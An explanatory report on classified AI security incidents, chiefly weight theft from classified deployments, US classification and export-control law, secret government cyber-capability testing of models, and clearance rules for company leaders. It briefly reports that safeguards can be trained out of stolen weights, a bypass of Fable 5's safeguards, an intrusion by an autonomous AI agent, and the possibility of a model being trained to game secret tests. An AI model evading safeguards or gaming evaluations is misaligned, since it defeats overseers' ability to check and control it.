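# Classified AI security incidents and what the developer may disclose

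## What classification does to news of a weight leak

A classified AI security incident is a breach or suspected breach of an AI system about which a government has classified some of the facts. For companies that build large AI models, one of the gravest is a leak of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. A company that loses weights from its own commercial servers decides whom to tell and when, within the limits of breach-notification and securities law. If the weights leak from a system the US government uses for secret work, officials may classify facts about the leak. An employee of the developer, the company that trained the model, could then be committing a crime by repeating those facts to a customer who runs the same software.

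Specialists in AI security have two priorities that are hard to reconcile after such an incident. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked possible projects by importance. They put a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, and trusted channels for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second. (Some of the authors disclose that they work for firms that could profit from the paper's advice, but these two items are not among the ones they flag.) Keeping a theft secret can protect the intelligence source that revealed it, but it also keeps other developers from learning from the theft.

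### Why nobody can recall a copy

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of them, a little at a time, to improve the model's output. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips and uses separate serving software to pass each request through them and send back the answer. The same serving software can run many different models, and a flaw in it can expose whichever weights it has loaded.

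In a study of how to protect weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) explained why a thief would target them rather than the training data or the code. Anyone reproducing a leading model would have to pay for all of its training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who already has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent for about 750 words of output, and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. These prices are two years old, but they show that running a stolen model costs far less than training one.

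Most of the developer's safeguards stop working once the weights are stolen. A company that serves its own model can watch accounts, filter requests and ban abusers, but it can't do any of this for a copy on somebody else's hardware. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, New York University cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos said the safeguards on models with public weights are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. The same is true of stolen weights. The stolen model keeps the refusals that the developer trained into it, but whoever holds the file can train them out.

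A developer cannot undo the theft of its model's weights. A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, but a stolen copy of the weights works without any contact with the developer. The copy stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, though newer models will gradually make it less valuable. A warning therefore does little to get the stolen model back. It is useful to other people, chiefly those who run the same serving software and can still close the flaw, and those who may have to deal with whatever the thief does next.

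### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, grades its cloud environments by "impact level". Level 6 holds information up to Secret and level 7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). On 1 May 2026 the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies had agreed to deploy AI on networks at both levels: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement did not specify which models would run on which systems. The agreements left out Anthropic, the maker of Claude, after a contract dispute that DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) traced to ethical limits on the use of AI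 in warfare and surveillance.

Until then the department had relied heavily on Anthropic for classified work. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of that work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that users of Maven, Palantir's military data platform, were now working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, reported in June that Amazon's cloud business had opened a Secret-level service for contractors that do classified work.

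IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) explains that SIPRNet, a Pentagon network for classified information, and JWICS, its network for Top Secret material, have no connection to outside networks. A program on such a network cannot send requests to the developer's public servers, so somebody has to carry the weights and the serving software inside and install them in a cloud region (a separate group of data centres) that only cleared staff can operate. This puts a complete copy of the model in a place that most of the developer's engineers cannot enter.

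Installing a model on classified systems can both increase and reduce the risk of theft. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, and each classified installation adds one. But RAND also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and a classified region is off the internet. A thief would probably need an insider, or hostile code that arrives with a software update. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker cited by IBTimes UK, warned that such code can behave normally on an unclassified system and differently after someone moves it to a classified one without adequate review.

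### What binds the people who know

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification according to the harm that an official could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is damage to national security, Secret if it is serious damage, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave damage.

A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to receive information up to a given classification level. To receive a particular piece of classified information, the person must also have a need to know, which means that whoever holds the information has concluded that the person requires it for a lawful government task. A developer's head of security may hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to hear about a Secret incident on a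 contract that she does not work on.

The company itself needs a facility clearance, which is the government's determination that a firm is eligible for classified work at a certain level, given its ownership, senior managers and security arrangements. A firm cannot apply for one on its own; an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires access. The facility clearance does not cover the firm's employees, who are cleared individually.

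Anyone given access to classified information first signs the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, Standard Form 312 (SF-312). The agreement is a personal commitment to the US government that continues after the signatory's job and clearance end. It covers classified information even if it is unmarked or was shared only in conversation. It also covers information that meets the standards for classification while officials are still deciding whether to classify it, as is likely in the first days after a breach. A signatory who is unsure whether something is classified has to ask an authorised official before disclosing it.

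A person who wilfully passes national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison under section 793 of title 18, part of the Espionage Act. Section 798 sets the same maximum for disclosing classified information about communications intelligence. Under the agreements, the government can also revoke the person's clearance and the company's facility clearance, end the contracts that depend on them, and sue to stop a disclosure or recover any money the person made from it.

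Three other kinds of protected information come up in the same incidents, and none of them is classified as such:

- A trade secret is information that is valuable to a company because its rivals lack it, and the company may reveal it whenever it likes.
- Controlled unclassified information is government-related material, such as some network plans, that officials have not classified but that law or policy still restricts.
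- Export-controlled technology is technology that nobody may pass to certain countries or foreign nationals without a licence, whether or not it is classified.

The last regime, export control, has already been applied directly to AI models. The administration suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. The suspension did not require classifying the models. In *Lawmakers demand answers*, from Representative Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked the Commerce Secretary what analysis lay behind the export controls. In a weight leak, the categories overlap. The weights remain the developer's trade secret and may be export-controlled, while the statement that somebody copied them from a particular agency's system may be classified. The developer may therefore lack permission to report where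 its own property was stolen.

### What the public record shows about weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence, found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier reported that one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers before a copy appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak began with a break-in, so whether they were thefts depends on the definition. The Mistral leak is more instructive for classified deployments because the weights got out through a customer that held its own copy.

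The nearest thing to a new case came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that intruders entered the company's development machines on 24 October through an outside cloud provider and reached billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Greig does not mention weights, but the Russian business outlet Inc. Russia listed them among the data that Fireworks said, in its statement of 9 November, had been exposed. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), relaying Bloomberg, added that a separate breach earlier in October had in some cases reached partly built models. None of these accounts identifies whose weights they were. Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, which anyone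 may download, so the loss would matter mainly if the files were versions that customers had adapted for themselves. These reports are therefore weak evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights.

The Fireworks case is better evidence of how news of an intrusion spreads when no official has classified anything. Cursor, a maker of coding software that used Fireworks, warned its own customers on 30 October, six days after the second intrusion. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, was quicker in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the same week the company detected an intrusion, described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system and listed the kinds of data reached, internal datasets and credentials, while the company was still checking whether the attack had touched customers' data. The disclosure reported no theft of weights.

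A theft from a classified region could leave no such trail. The people with first-hand knowledge would have signed the SF-312 nondisclosure agreement, and the developer might never publish a notice or might omit the location from it. Researchers who tally published cases would get the same number whether there had been no classified thefts or several. Even for incidents on unclassified defence systems, the public may have to rely on the press. According to an October 2026 WIRED investigation, reported by IBTimes UK, an Accenture contractor connected a personal AI agent to a Pentagon environment for about two months. Accenture called the allegations meritless, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the state of the systems.

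Still, there are some reasons to think that few models have been stolen from classified systems. Classified deployments of frontier models are few and recent, so there have been few opportunities, and a thief who sold or published the weights would reveal the theft. But a state that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep quiet. The public record therefore suggests that theft is closer to rare for commercial systems, but leaves its frequency unknown for classified ones.

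### The example case

In a hypothetical incident, a defence agency uses the developer's model in a commercial cloud provider's Secret-level region. Someone has probably copied the weights by exploiting a flaw in the serving software. The agency learned this from both an intelligence source and access logs in the region, and it has told the few developer employees who work on the contract and hold the right clearance. The developer also uses the same model version and serving software for 40 commercial customers unconnected to the agency.

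| Fact | In the example case | Who knows it at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release that the agency and the 40 customers all use | Developer, cloud provider and agency |
| Probable copying | Someone probably took a full set of weights from the Secret region | Agency, then the developer's cleared staff |
| Flaw | A defect in the serving software that gave access to the weights | The developer's cleared engineers, who found it after the agency's warning |
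| Agency and system | Which agency ran the model, and on which system | Developer, cloud provider and agency |
| Suspected actor | The group that the agency holds responsible | Agency |
| Method of detection | An intelligence source, together with access logs | Agency |
| Date | The day of the probable copying | Agency, then the developer's cleared staff |

The developer knew the model version before the incident but learned the suspected actor's identity only from the agency. The flaw is harder to categorize. It is in the developer's own code, and any competent engineer could have found it on an ordinary commercial server, but the developer's engineers looked for it because of a classified warning.

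## Deciding which facts of the incident are classified

Government officials, not the developer, decide which of the seven facts the developer may repeat. They work under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which also sets the three classification levels. A president can replace such an order without asking Congress, as Obama did when he revoked Bill Clinton's 1995 order and George W. Bush's amendments to it. The 2009 order still appears to be in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* describes it in the present tense as the guidance for agencies, and there is no sign that a later president has replaced it.

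### The four conditions

Under section 1.1 of the order, an official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official is an original classification authority, meaning someone with written authority to classify information in the first place.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had somebody produce it, or controls it.
3. The information concerns a subject listed in section 1.4.
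4. The official concludes that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The authority to classify information belongs to the president, the vice president and agency heads, who can delegate it in writing to other government officials. Those officials lose it temporarily if they miss their annual training. Nobody at the developer can hold it. The programme manager who telephones the developer about the leak may not hold it either, in which case he is passing on somebody else's decision. The developer can usually find out who made it, because an official who classifies something has to record his or her identity, the section 1.4 subject that justifies the decision, and a date or event that will end the classification.

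The declassification date is normally no more than ten years away, though it can be 25. A stolen model will probably stop mattering in less than ten years. The intelligence source who reported the theft may need protection for much longer, and the order has a separate rule for human sources.

Section 1.4 lists eight subjects, and a leak of model weights fits several of them. These include intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure that relate to national security. An accusation against another state would fall under foreign relations. The subject of scientific, technological and economic matters relating to national security is broad enough to cover most facts about a frontier model on a defence network, so an agency will seldom have trouble finding a subject that applies.

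The damage condition excludes more facts. The order defines damage as harm to the national defence or foreign relations, and the official has to connect that harm to the particular fact. If the public learned that a source had seen the thieves with the weights, the thieves could go looking for the source. Harm from publishing the model's version number is much harder to describe. The order requires the official to be able to give this reasoning, but not to show it to the developer.

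### Does a private company's model belong on the list?

Under the order's ownership condition, an agency can classify the weights of a model that the developer trained with its own money only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls them. The order defines "information" as knowledge or documents with one of those connections to the government, whatever their physical form, so a file of numbers can qualify.

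The government's best argument is that it controls the agency's copy, which is on a system that only cleared people chosen by the agency can enter. The order does not require ownership if the government has control. The argument is stronger if the developer has trained the model further on the agency's secret documents. That training produces new weights, which the developer made for the government, and a thief might be able to extract passages of the documents from them.

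The developer's best argument is that an agency can control one copy of the weights without controlling the information in them. An agency that has a commercial spreadsheet program on a Secret network does not control the same program in an accountant's office. Clinton's order defined control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated these weights. Obama's order dropped that definition without replacing it, so the meaning of the word is now more open to argument. The Defense Department's 2006 security manual for contractors, which federal regulations have since replaced, supports the developer. Under the manual, information that a contractor had developed outside a classified contract could be classified only if it incorporated classified material the contractor had already seen, or if the government had first acquired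 a proprietary interest in it.

The consequences of classifying the standard release also support the developer's position. Engineers who hold the original weights would be handling classified information without clearances, and the developer would be using that information to serve 40 commercial customers. The standard release therefore probably fails the ownership condition, though a version adapted on agency data probably meets it.

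This helps the developer less than it might hope, because most of what it would like to tell people concerns the theft, which the government learned about from its own logs and its own source. Owning the weights gives the developer no rights over the government's knowledge of who took them.

### Bad reasons, doubtful cases and the 30-day rule

Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. If the agency had received an update for the serving software months before the theft and never installed it, officials could not classify that fact to protect whoever was responsible.

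The ban concerns an official's reason for classifying a fact, however, and a fact can be both embarrassing and sensitive. If the date of the missed update would help the thieves work out how the agency detected them, an official could have a legitimate reason to classify it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the official was acting for that reason or to avoid embarrassment. The order provides for sanctions, including reprimand, suspension and removal, against officials who classify information improperly, even through negligence, but it gives the developer no right to sue. An employee who holds the information and thinks it was classified improperly can formally challenge the classification inside the government.

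Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify something are supposed to leave it unclassified, and those who are unsure of the level are supposed to choose the lower one. This does not allow the developer's employees to disclose information when they are unsure, because the SF-312 obliges them to ask first and wait for an answer.

The developer may also produce sensitive information itself. In the example case, its cleared engineers write a report on the flaw that no official has yet seen. Under Section 1.3(e), a contractor who produces information and believes it requires classification must protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to the agency responsible for the subject. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

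The 30 days are a problem when the incident involves a software flaw, since the 40 commercial customers may be running vulnerable software all that time. The order does not specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline, so a developer would be reckless to treat silence as consent. The duty to submit information under section 1.3(e) depends on the contractor's own belief, so a developer that sincerely considers the flaw an ordinary bug does not have to submit it. But once the agency has told the developer that it is reviewing the report, the engineers would take a serious risk by discussing it, because the SF-312 can bind them even before a decision.

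### How the decision reaches the developer

Most people who mark documents as classified are copying an earlier decision. During the 2010s, agencies reported tens of thousands of original classification decisions a year and tens of millions of derivative ones, in which someone carried an existing classification into a new document. The developer's cleared staff make only derivative decisions, and they rely on two documents to do so.

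The first is a security classification guide. An original classification authority issues it for a programme or system, and it sets out which facts are classified, at what level and for how long. A typical guide for an AI deployment might treat the agency's use of commercial models as unclassified and the particular system's weaknesses as Secret. An official responsible for the programme must approve the guide personally and in writing. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, counted more than 2,000 guides in use when Obama signed the order.

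The second is a contract form, the DD 254, or Department of Defense Contract Security Classification Specification. It lists the facility clearance the work requires, the kinds of classified information the company will receive, where the company may keep that information, and which guides apply. If the developer is a subcontractor to the cloud provider, it gets its DD 254 from the cloud provider. The form also bars the contractor from publicly releasing information about the contract, even unclassified information, until the government approves, so a fact that no guide mentions may still need approval before it can go into a press release.

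The classification guide may have no entry for stolen weights. The developer's staff would then have to fit the theft under a general entry such as "vulnerabilities of the system", and cautious people will read that entry broadly because they can lose their clearances for underclassifying. The alternatives are to ask the agency for a decision during the emergency or to settle the entries before deployment.

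Derivative classification works paragraph by paragraph. If the agency sends a Secret warning and an engineer writes an internal report about it, the paragraph that summarises the warning is Secret, and she has to identify herself, cite the warning as her source and copy its declassification date. Paraphrasing counts as derivative classification under the order, so rewording the warning does not remove these requirements. The paragraph that explains the defect in the developer's code may be unclassified. If only a small part of a report is classified, writers should move that part to a classified addendum whenever practicable, so that more people can read the main text.

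A collection of unclassified facts can be classified. Section 1.7(e) allows this if the facts together reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone, and that connection itself meets the conditions for classification. Suppose the developer wants to tell its customers three unclassified facts: which model version was affected, that the flaw was exploited in an isolated government region, and the week in which it happened. The War Department has publicly named the companies whose AI it is putting on its classified networks, so a reader who combined the developer's notice with that list and an old contract announcement might identify the agency. People in the developer's communications team who have no clearance can't reliably spot this problem, because they don't know what the facts would reveal together.

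### Why a press leak changes little

Facts about the theft may remain classified even after a newspaper reports them. Under section 1.1(c) of the order, an unauthorised disclosure of the same or similar information does not automatically declassify them. An authorised official has to decide to declassify them.

The rule's justification is that confirmation adds information even when millions of people have already read the story. A foreign intelligence service that reads an anonymously sourced article doesn't know whether the source was right or whether the government planted the story. A statement from the developer would settle the question. If the article has the agency right but the date wrong, a spokesman who corrects the date also confirms the rest.

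A reasonable objection is that once a fact is widely known and obviously true, a ban on repeating it protects very little and stops the best-informed people from correcting mistakes. The order lets officials declassify the fact for this reason, but it does not let the developer disclose it on the same grounds.

When the government itself has declassified a fact and properly released it, section 1.7(c) lets the agency classify it again only if the agency head personally approves in writing and the information can reasonably be recovered without drawing attention to it. If the agency has already confirmed the incident in an official public statement, the developer should keep a copy, because the statement is a much safer basis for speaking than any newspaper article.

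### Sorting the seven facts

The table applies these rules to the example case, assuming the guide contains only general entries for the system. An agency with a more detailed guide could reach different answers.

| Fact | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Unclassified by itself | The developer created the release and uses it for 40 commercial customers. |
| Probable copying | Classified | The government learned of it from its own logs and source. Confirmation would warn the thieves. |
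| Flaw | Disputed | The defect is in the developer's commercial code, but a classified warning led the engineers to it. |
| Agency and system | Use of the model may be public; the link to the theft is classified | The link exposes a weakness in a national security system. |
| Suspected actor | Classified | The accusation rests on intelligence and may affect foreign relations. |
| Method of detection | Classified, perhaps at a higher level than the rest | Disclosure could cost the government its source. |
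| Date | Classified in this setting | It helps the thieves work out how quickly the agency noticed, and the developer knows it only from the agency. |

Only the flaw is in real dispute, and it is also the fact that other customers most need.

### A flaw that the developer could have found alone

The order restricts information that has one of the required connections to the government, not everything on the same subject. If an engineer without a clearance finds a bug in her employer's software while testing a commercial server, the government neither produced nor controls what she has learned. If an agency holds a classified report on the same bug, that report stays classified, but her notes are not a copy of it. The order has no express rule on independent discovery, so the conclusion that it does not restrict her findings is an inference from the ownership condition, though a fairly strong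 one.

Vulnerabilities of national security systems are a listed subject, but that is only one of the conditions for classification. The agency can classify the fact that its system has a particular flaw, but a description of the flaw itself, such as "This function lets a request read memory that it should not," is about the developer's product.

In the example case the developer's position is worse, because its cleared engineers found the flaw after the agency warned them. The agency can argue that the engineers would not have looked at that code without classified information, that they did the work for the government, and that announcing the result so soon would reveal the warning. The developer can reply that a description of the defective code contains nothing from the warning and could have been written by any competent reviewer. Both arguments have merit, and the cleared engineers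 should not act as if the developer is right until an authorised official has ruled. The developer's best option is to ask the agency promptly to confirm in writing that the technical description, without any mention of the incident, is unclassified.

The other protection is a separate team that never hears about the incident. It works a little like clean-room design, in which programmers write a competing product without ever seeing the original's code, so that nobody can accuse them of copying it. For the developer, the arrangement would have these parts:

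- The team consists of people with no access to the classified contract, and its manager has none either.
- It reviews the commercial serving software continuously, on a schedule that the developer set before any warning arrived.
- It chooses its own targets and keeps dated records of what it tested, with which tools and why.
- Cleared staff make no suggestions about where it should look and do not alter its schedule or budget because of something classified.

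The last part is the hardest to follow. A cleared engineer who knows where the flaw is will be tempted to suggest that the team take another look at one module. Even if she quoted none of the warning, this would disclose its most useful part to people who are not entitled to receive it. It would also ruin the developer's evidence that the team found the flaw independently. A review of all the serving software the day after the warning is less specific, but it still raises the suspicion that the warning prompted it, so the developer should clear it with the agency first.

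Under this arrangement, people inside the company who know about a danger to 40 customers have to hope that their colleagues on the separate team find the flaw, which may take months or never happen. The arrangement is therefore a poor substitute for the agency's permission, and useful mainly if that permission is slow or doesn't come.

Its chances have probably improved, however, because AI models have become good at finding flaws. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, Forrest (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in every operating system and every browser in Anthropic's own tests. A developer with such a model could run it over its own serving software every night. Anthropic's figures are not independent, but if they are roughly right, the commercial team could often plausibly have found the flaw by itself, and a dated scan would prove that it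 did.

### Powers that reach private information directly

Executive Order 13526 covers only information connected to the government. Some statutes have no such requirement. If one of them applies, the developer may have to keep information secret or withhold the weights from certain people, even if it wins the argument about ownership.

The Atomic Energy Act uses the term Restricted Data for information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Executive Order 13526 leaves such data to the Act. No official has to classify it, so lawyers often call it "born secret". The government has long held that this applies to privately developed information too.

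The US government tested the claim in court in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had written the article from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary injunction against publication, citing the risk of nuclear war. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the magazine published the article that autumn. No appeal court decided whether the government could stop people from publishing a secret they had worked out themselves.

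The case only weakly supports secrecy about stolen weights. Warren relied on a statute about nuclear weapons and on a danger he thought exceptional, and no comparable law makes AI models classified from the moment they are created. The Act would matter in a weight leak mainly if a nuclear weapons agency had fine-tuned the stolen model on its own design data.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but it works through the patent system. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. It can cover an invention in which the government has no property interest, though the applicant can claim compensation. Someone who wilfully discloses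 the invention can go to prison for up to two years.

Few developers would try to patent a file of weights, and none would try to patent a bug, so this Act would rarely matter after a leak. It could matter if the developer tried to patent its fix or a new way of protecting weights. Until the Patent Office finished its review, the developer would risk a secrecy order on a technique that it wanted other companies to adopt.

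Export control is the power that the government has used on frontier models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It switched them off for all customers because it could not quickly tell who was foreign. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later wrote that the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. By 1 July, according to MLex (2026), the company had announced that the government had lifted the controls.

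The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that it does not publish them. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed it and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). To classify a fact, an official has to establish a government connection to the information and be able to describe the damage its disclosure could cause. The department did not show Anthropic such a connection or describe the damage for this order.

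The department's power to do this is also disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from all countries. It also questions whether a user who receives an answer to a prompt has received an export, because export rules restrict the release of technology and users of Fable 5 never see its weights, architecture or source code. The department could respond that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on large numbers of its answers, but the essay argues that earlier rules do not treat the possibility of extraction as a release. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made similar arguments.

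The same reasoning is less helpful to a developer whose weights have leaked. According to the essay, giving someone access to the weights themselves probably does release technology. If the Commerce Department had sent a similar letter about the stolen model, the developer might need a licence before it let a foreign employee or a foreign forensic firm examine a copy. The department could also grant exemptions, as it did in June, when a later letter quoted by Tech Policy Press exempted listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Without a letter imposing the requirement, the controls are looser, because in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have put model weights in their own control category.

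The June export control order restricted who could use Anthropic's models but left the company free to talk about them. Anthropic announced the order the day it arrived, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. A warning to customers that somebody has copied a model contains no weights and need not include technical data that could be used to reconstruct them. Export control should therefore rarely prevent such a warning, but classification can prevent it entirely.

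### When the test results are secret

The government can also create classified information about a model that nobody has stolen. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which instructs agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Agencies are to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of seeing the result for its own model.

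The order pairs this with a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model in development is a covered frontier model, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. That access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that participating companies may have to answer more detailed questions about their architecture, training data and adversarial testing.

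The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but withheld. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to the same article. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to release results or reveal who took part. Companies can apparently disclose their own participation, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company had submitted its Astra model for review.

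There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A good test of cyber capability may contain unpublished vulnerabilities or reveal which attacks the NSA worries about. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to answer them, or to avoid answering them. These reasons apply less to a summary result, and even less to the unclassified framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that people have a right to know how the government interprets the law.

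Under Executive Order 13526, the results of a government test are easier to classify than the model's weights. The developer owns the model, but the government produced the score, so the score meets the order's ownership condition. The developer still owns its own tests and can publish them as long as it has not used the classified questions or result.

This distinction would matter in the days after a leak, when customers and foreign governments would want to know how much damage the thieves could do with the model. The developer might be unable to disclose the most relevant measurement. Other public sources are also becoming scarcer. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models had stopped publishing its research. The article does not suggest that anyone has classified the centre's work.

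The secret result could also contradict the developer's own. Suppose a developer publishes tests showing that its model is of little use to hackers, and its cleared staff then learn that the model scored above the threshold on the government's benchmark. They could not cite the score to correct the public record. If they ordered new public tests because of the score, they would face the same problem as the engineer who hints at where to look for a flaw. Unless the agency agreed to release the result, the developer would have to leave its published tests uncorrected, even though some of its staff had reason to think them wrong.

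## Telling executives and the board

In the example case, a few engineers know about the theft on the first day, and most of the people who run the developer do not. A chief executive or director has no special right to hear about it and, like an engineer, must have a clearance and a need to know. The rules for contractors are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, an article by the law firm Blank Rome, they were a Defense Department manual until February 2021, when the department made them a federal regulation and added duties for each company's most senior official.

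### Who needs a clearance and who can do without

The federal regulation *§ 117.7 Procedures* (eCFR) requires three company officials to hold clearances at the same level as the company's own. The senior management official, usually the chief executive, is accountable for the company's classified operations. The facility security officer directs the protection of classified information, and the insider threat official runs a programme for spotting employees who might steal or leak that information. One employee may be both security officer and insider threat official.

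The senior management official has to stay fully informed about the classified operations and base decisions on classified threat reports, and can't delegate accountability to a subordinate. A chief executive in this role therefore can't choose to be kept unaware of a theft. Blank Rome reported that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises cleared contractors for the Defense Department, was signalling that it would hold these officials accountable.

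Key management personnel include directors, majority owners and anyone else who can directly or indirectly influence the company's management or its classified work. The government can require a director to get a clearance, or it can let the company exclude her from access to classified information. To exclude her, the board passes a formal resolution and sends the government a copy. Using prescribed wording, the board declares that she will not need or have access to any classified information disclosed to the company, and that she holds no position from which she could harm the company's performance of its classified contracts. A narrower version of the resolution covers someone who may see Secret information but not Top Secret.

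Exclusion is routine and does not imply suspicion. DCSA's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2021) offers template resolutions for excluding directors, officers and parent organisations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for the firms it licenses, *§ 95.18 Key personnel*, works in nearly the same way.

An excluded director can still see everything unclassified, including the accounts, the source code and the developer's own test results. In the example case she could learn the model version and, if the agency confirmed that it was unclassified, the technical description of the flaw. She could not be told about the theft, and a chief executive who told her, even in a closed board meeting, would be making an unauthorised disclosure.

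Most foreign directors cannot get a clearance. The government can give a non-citizen limited access to Confidential or Secret information, but only if a particular contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable American is readily available. According to the eCFR, such access never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. Experience of running companies would hardly count as an unusual skill, so the board will normally exclude foreign directors from classified information for as long as they serve.

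A foreign investor can also affect who sits on the board. Several AI developers have raised money from Gulf sovereign funds. If a foreign investor is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company, the government may ask for a security control agreement. At least one cleared US citizen with no earlier involvement with the company or the investor must then join the board as an outside director. The company must also set up a Government Security Committee, a permanent board committee of cleared directors that makes sure the company follows the security rules. A developer with no such investor could choose to set up a similar committee.

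### When officers know more than the board

Even a cleared director may fail the need-to-know test, which for contractors depends on whether the person needs the information for work essential to a classified contract or programme. A director who wants to know because the theft threatens the company's value has a good reason, but it may not meet the test. She could argue that the board decides whether the company can carry on with the contract, and that the government puts cleared directors in charge of security at some foreign-owned firms. An agency might accept this argument from a director who oversees security and reject it from one who sets executives' pay. In practice the agency would make the final decision, because it decides who gets its warning.

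A chief executive can also know less than the security officer. Under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the board may temporarily exclude a new chief executive while the government investigates him, as long as a cleared employee can carry out his security duties. It may not temporarily exclude the security officer. If a developer changed its chief executive a month before the theft, its security officer could therefore know about the theft and be unable to tell him.

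The gap in what leaders know could be bigger at a developer that does its government work through a subsidiary. The government assesses parents and subsidiaries separately, and it may let the parent stay out of the classified work. The subsidiary's president might then know that somebody had stolen the parent's most valuable property while the parent's chief executive and whole board did not.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

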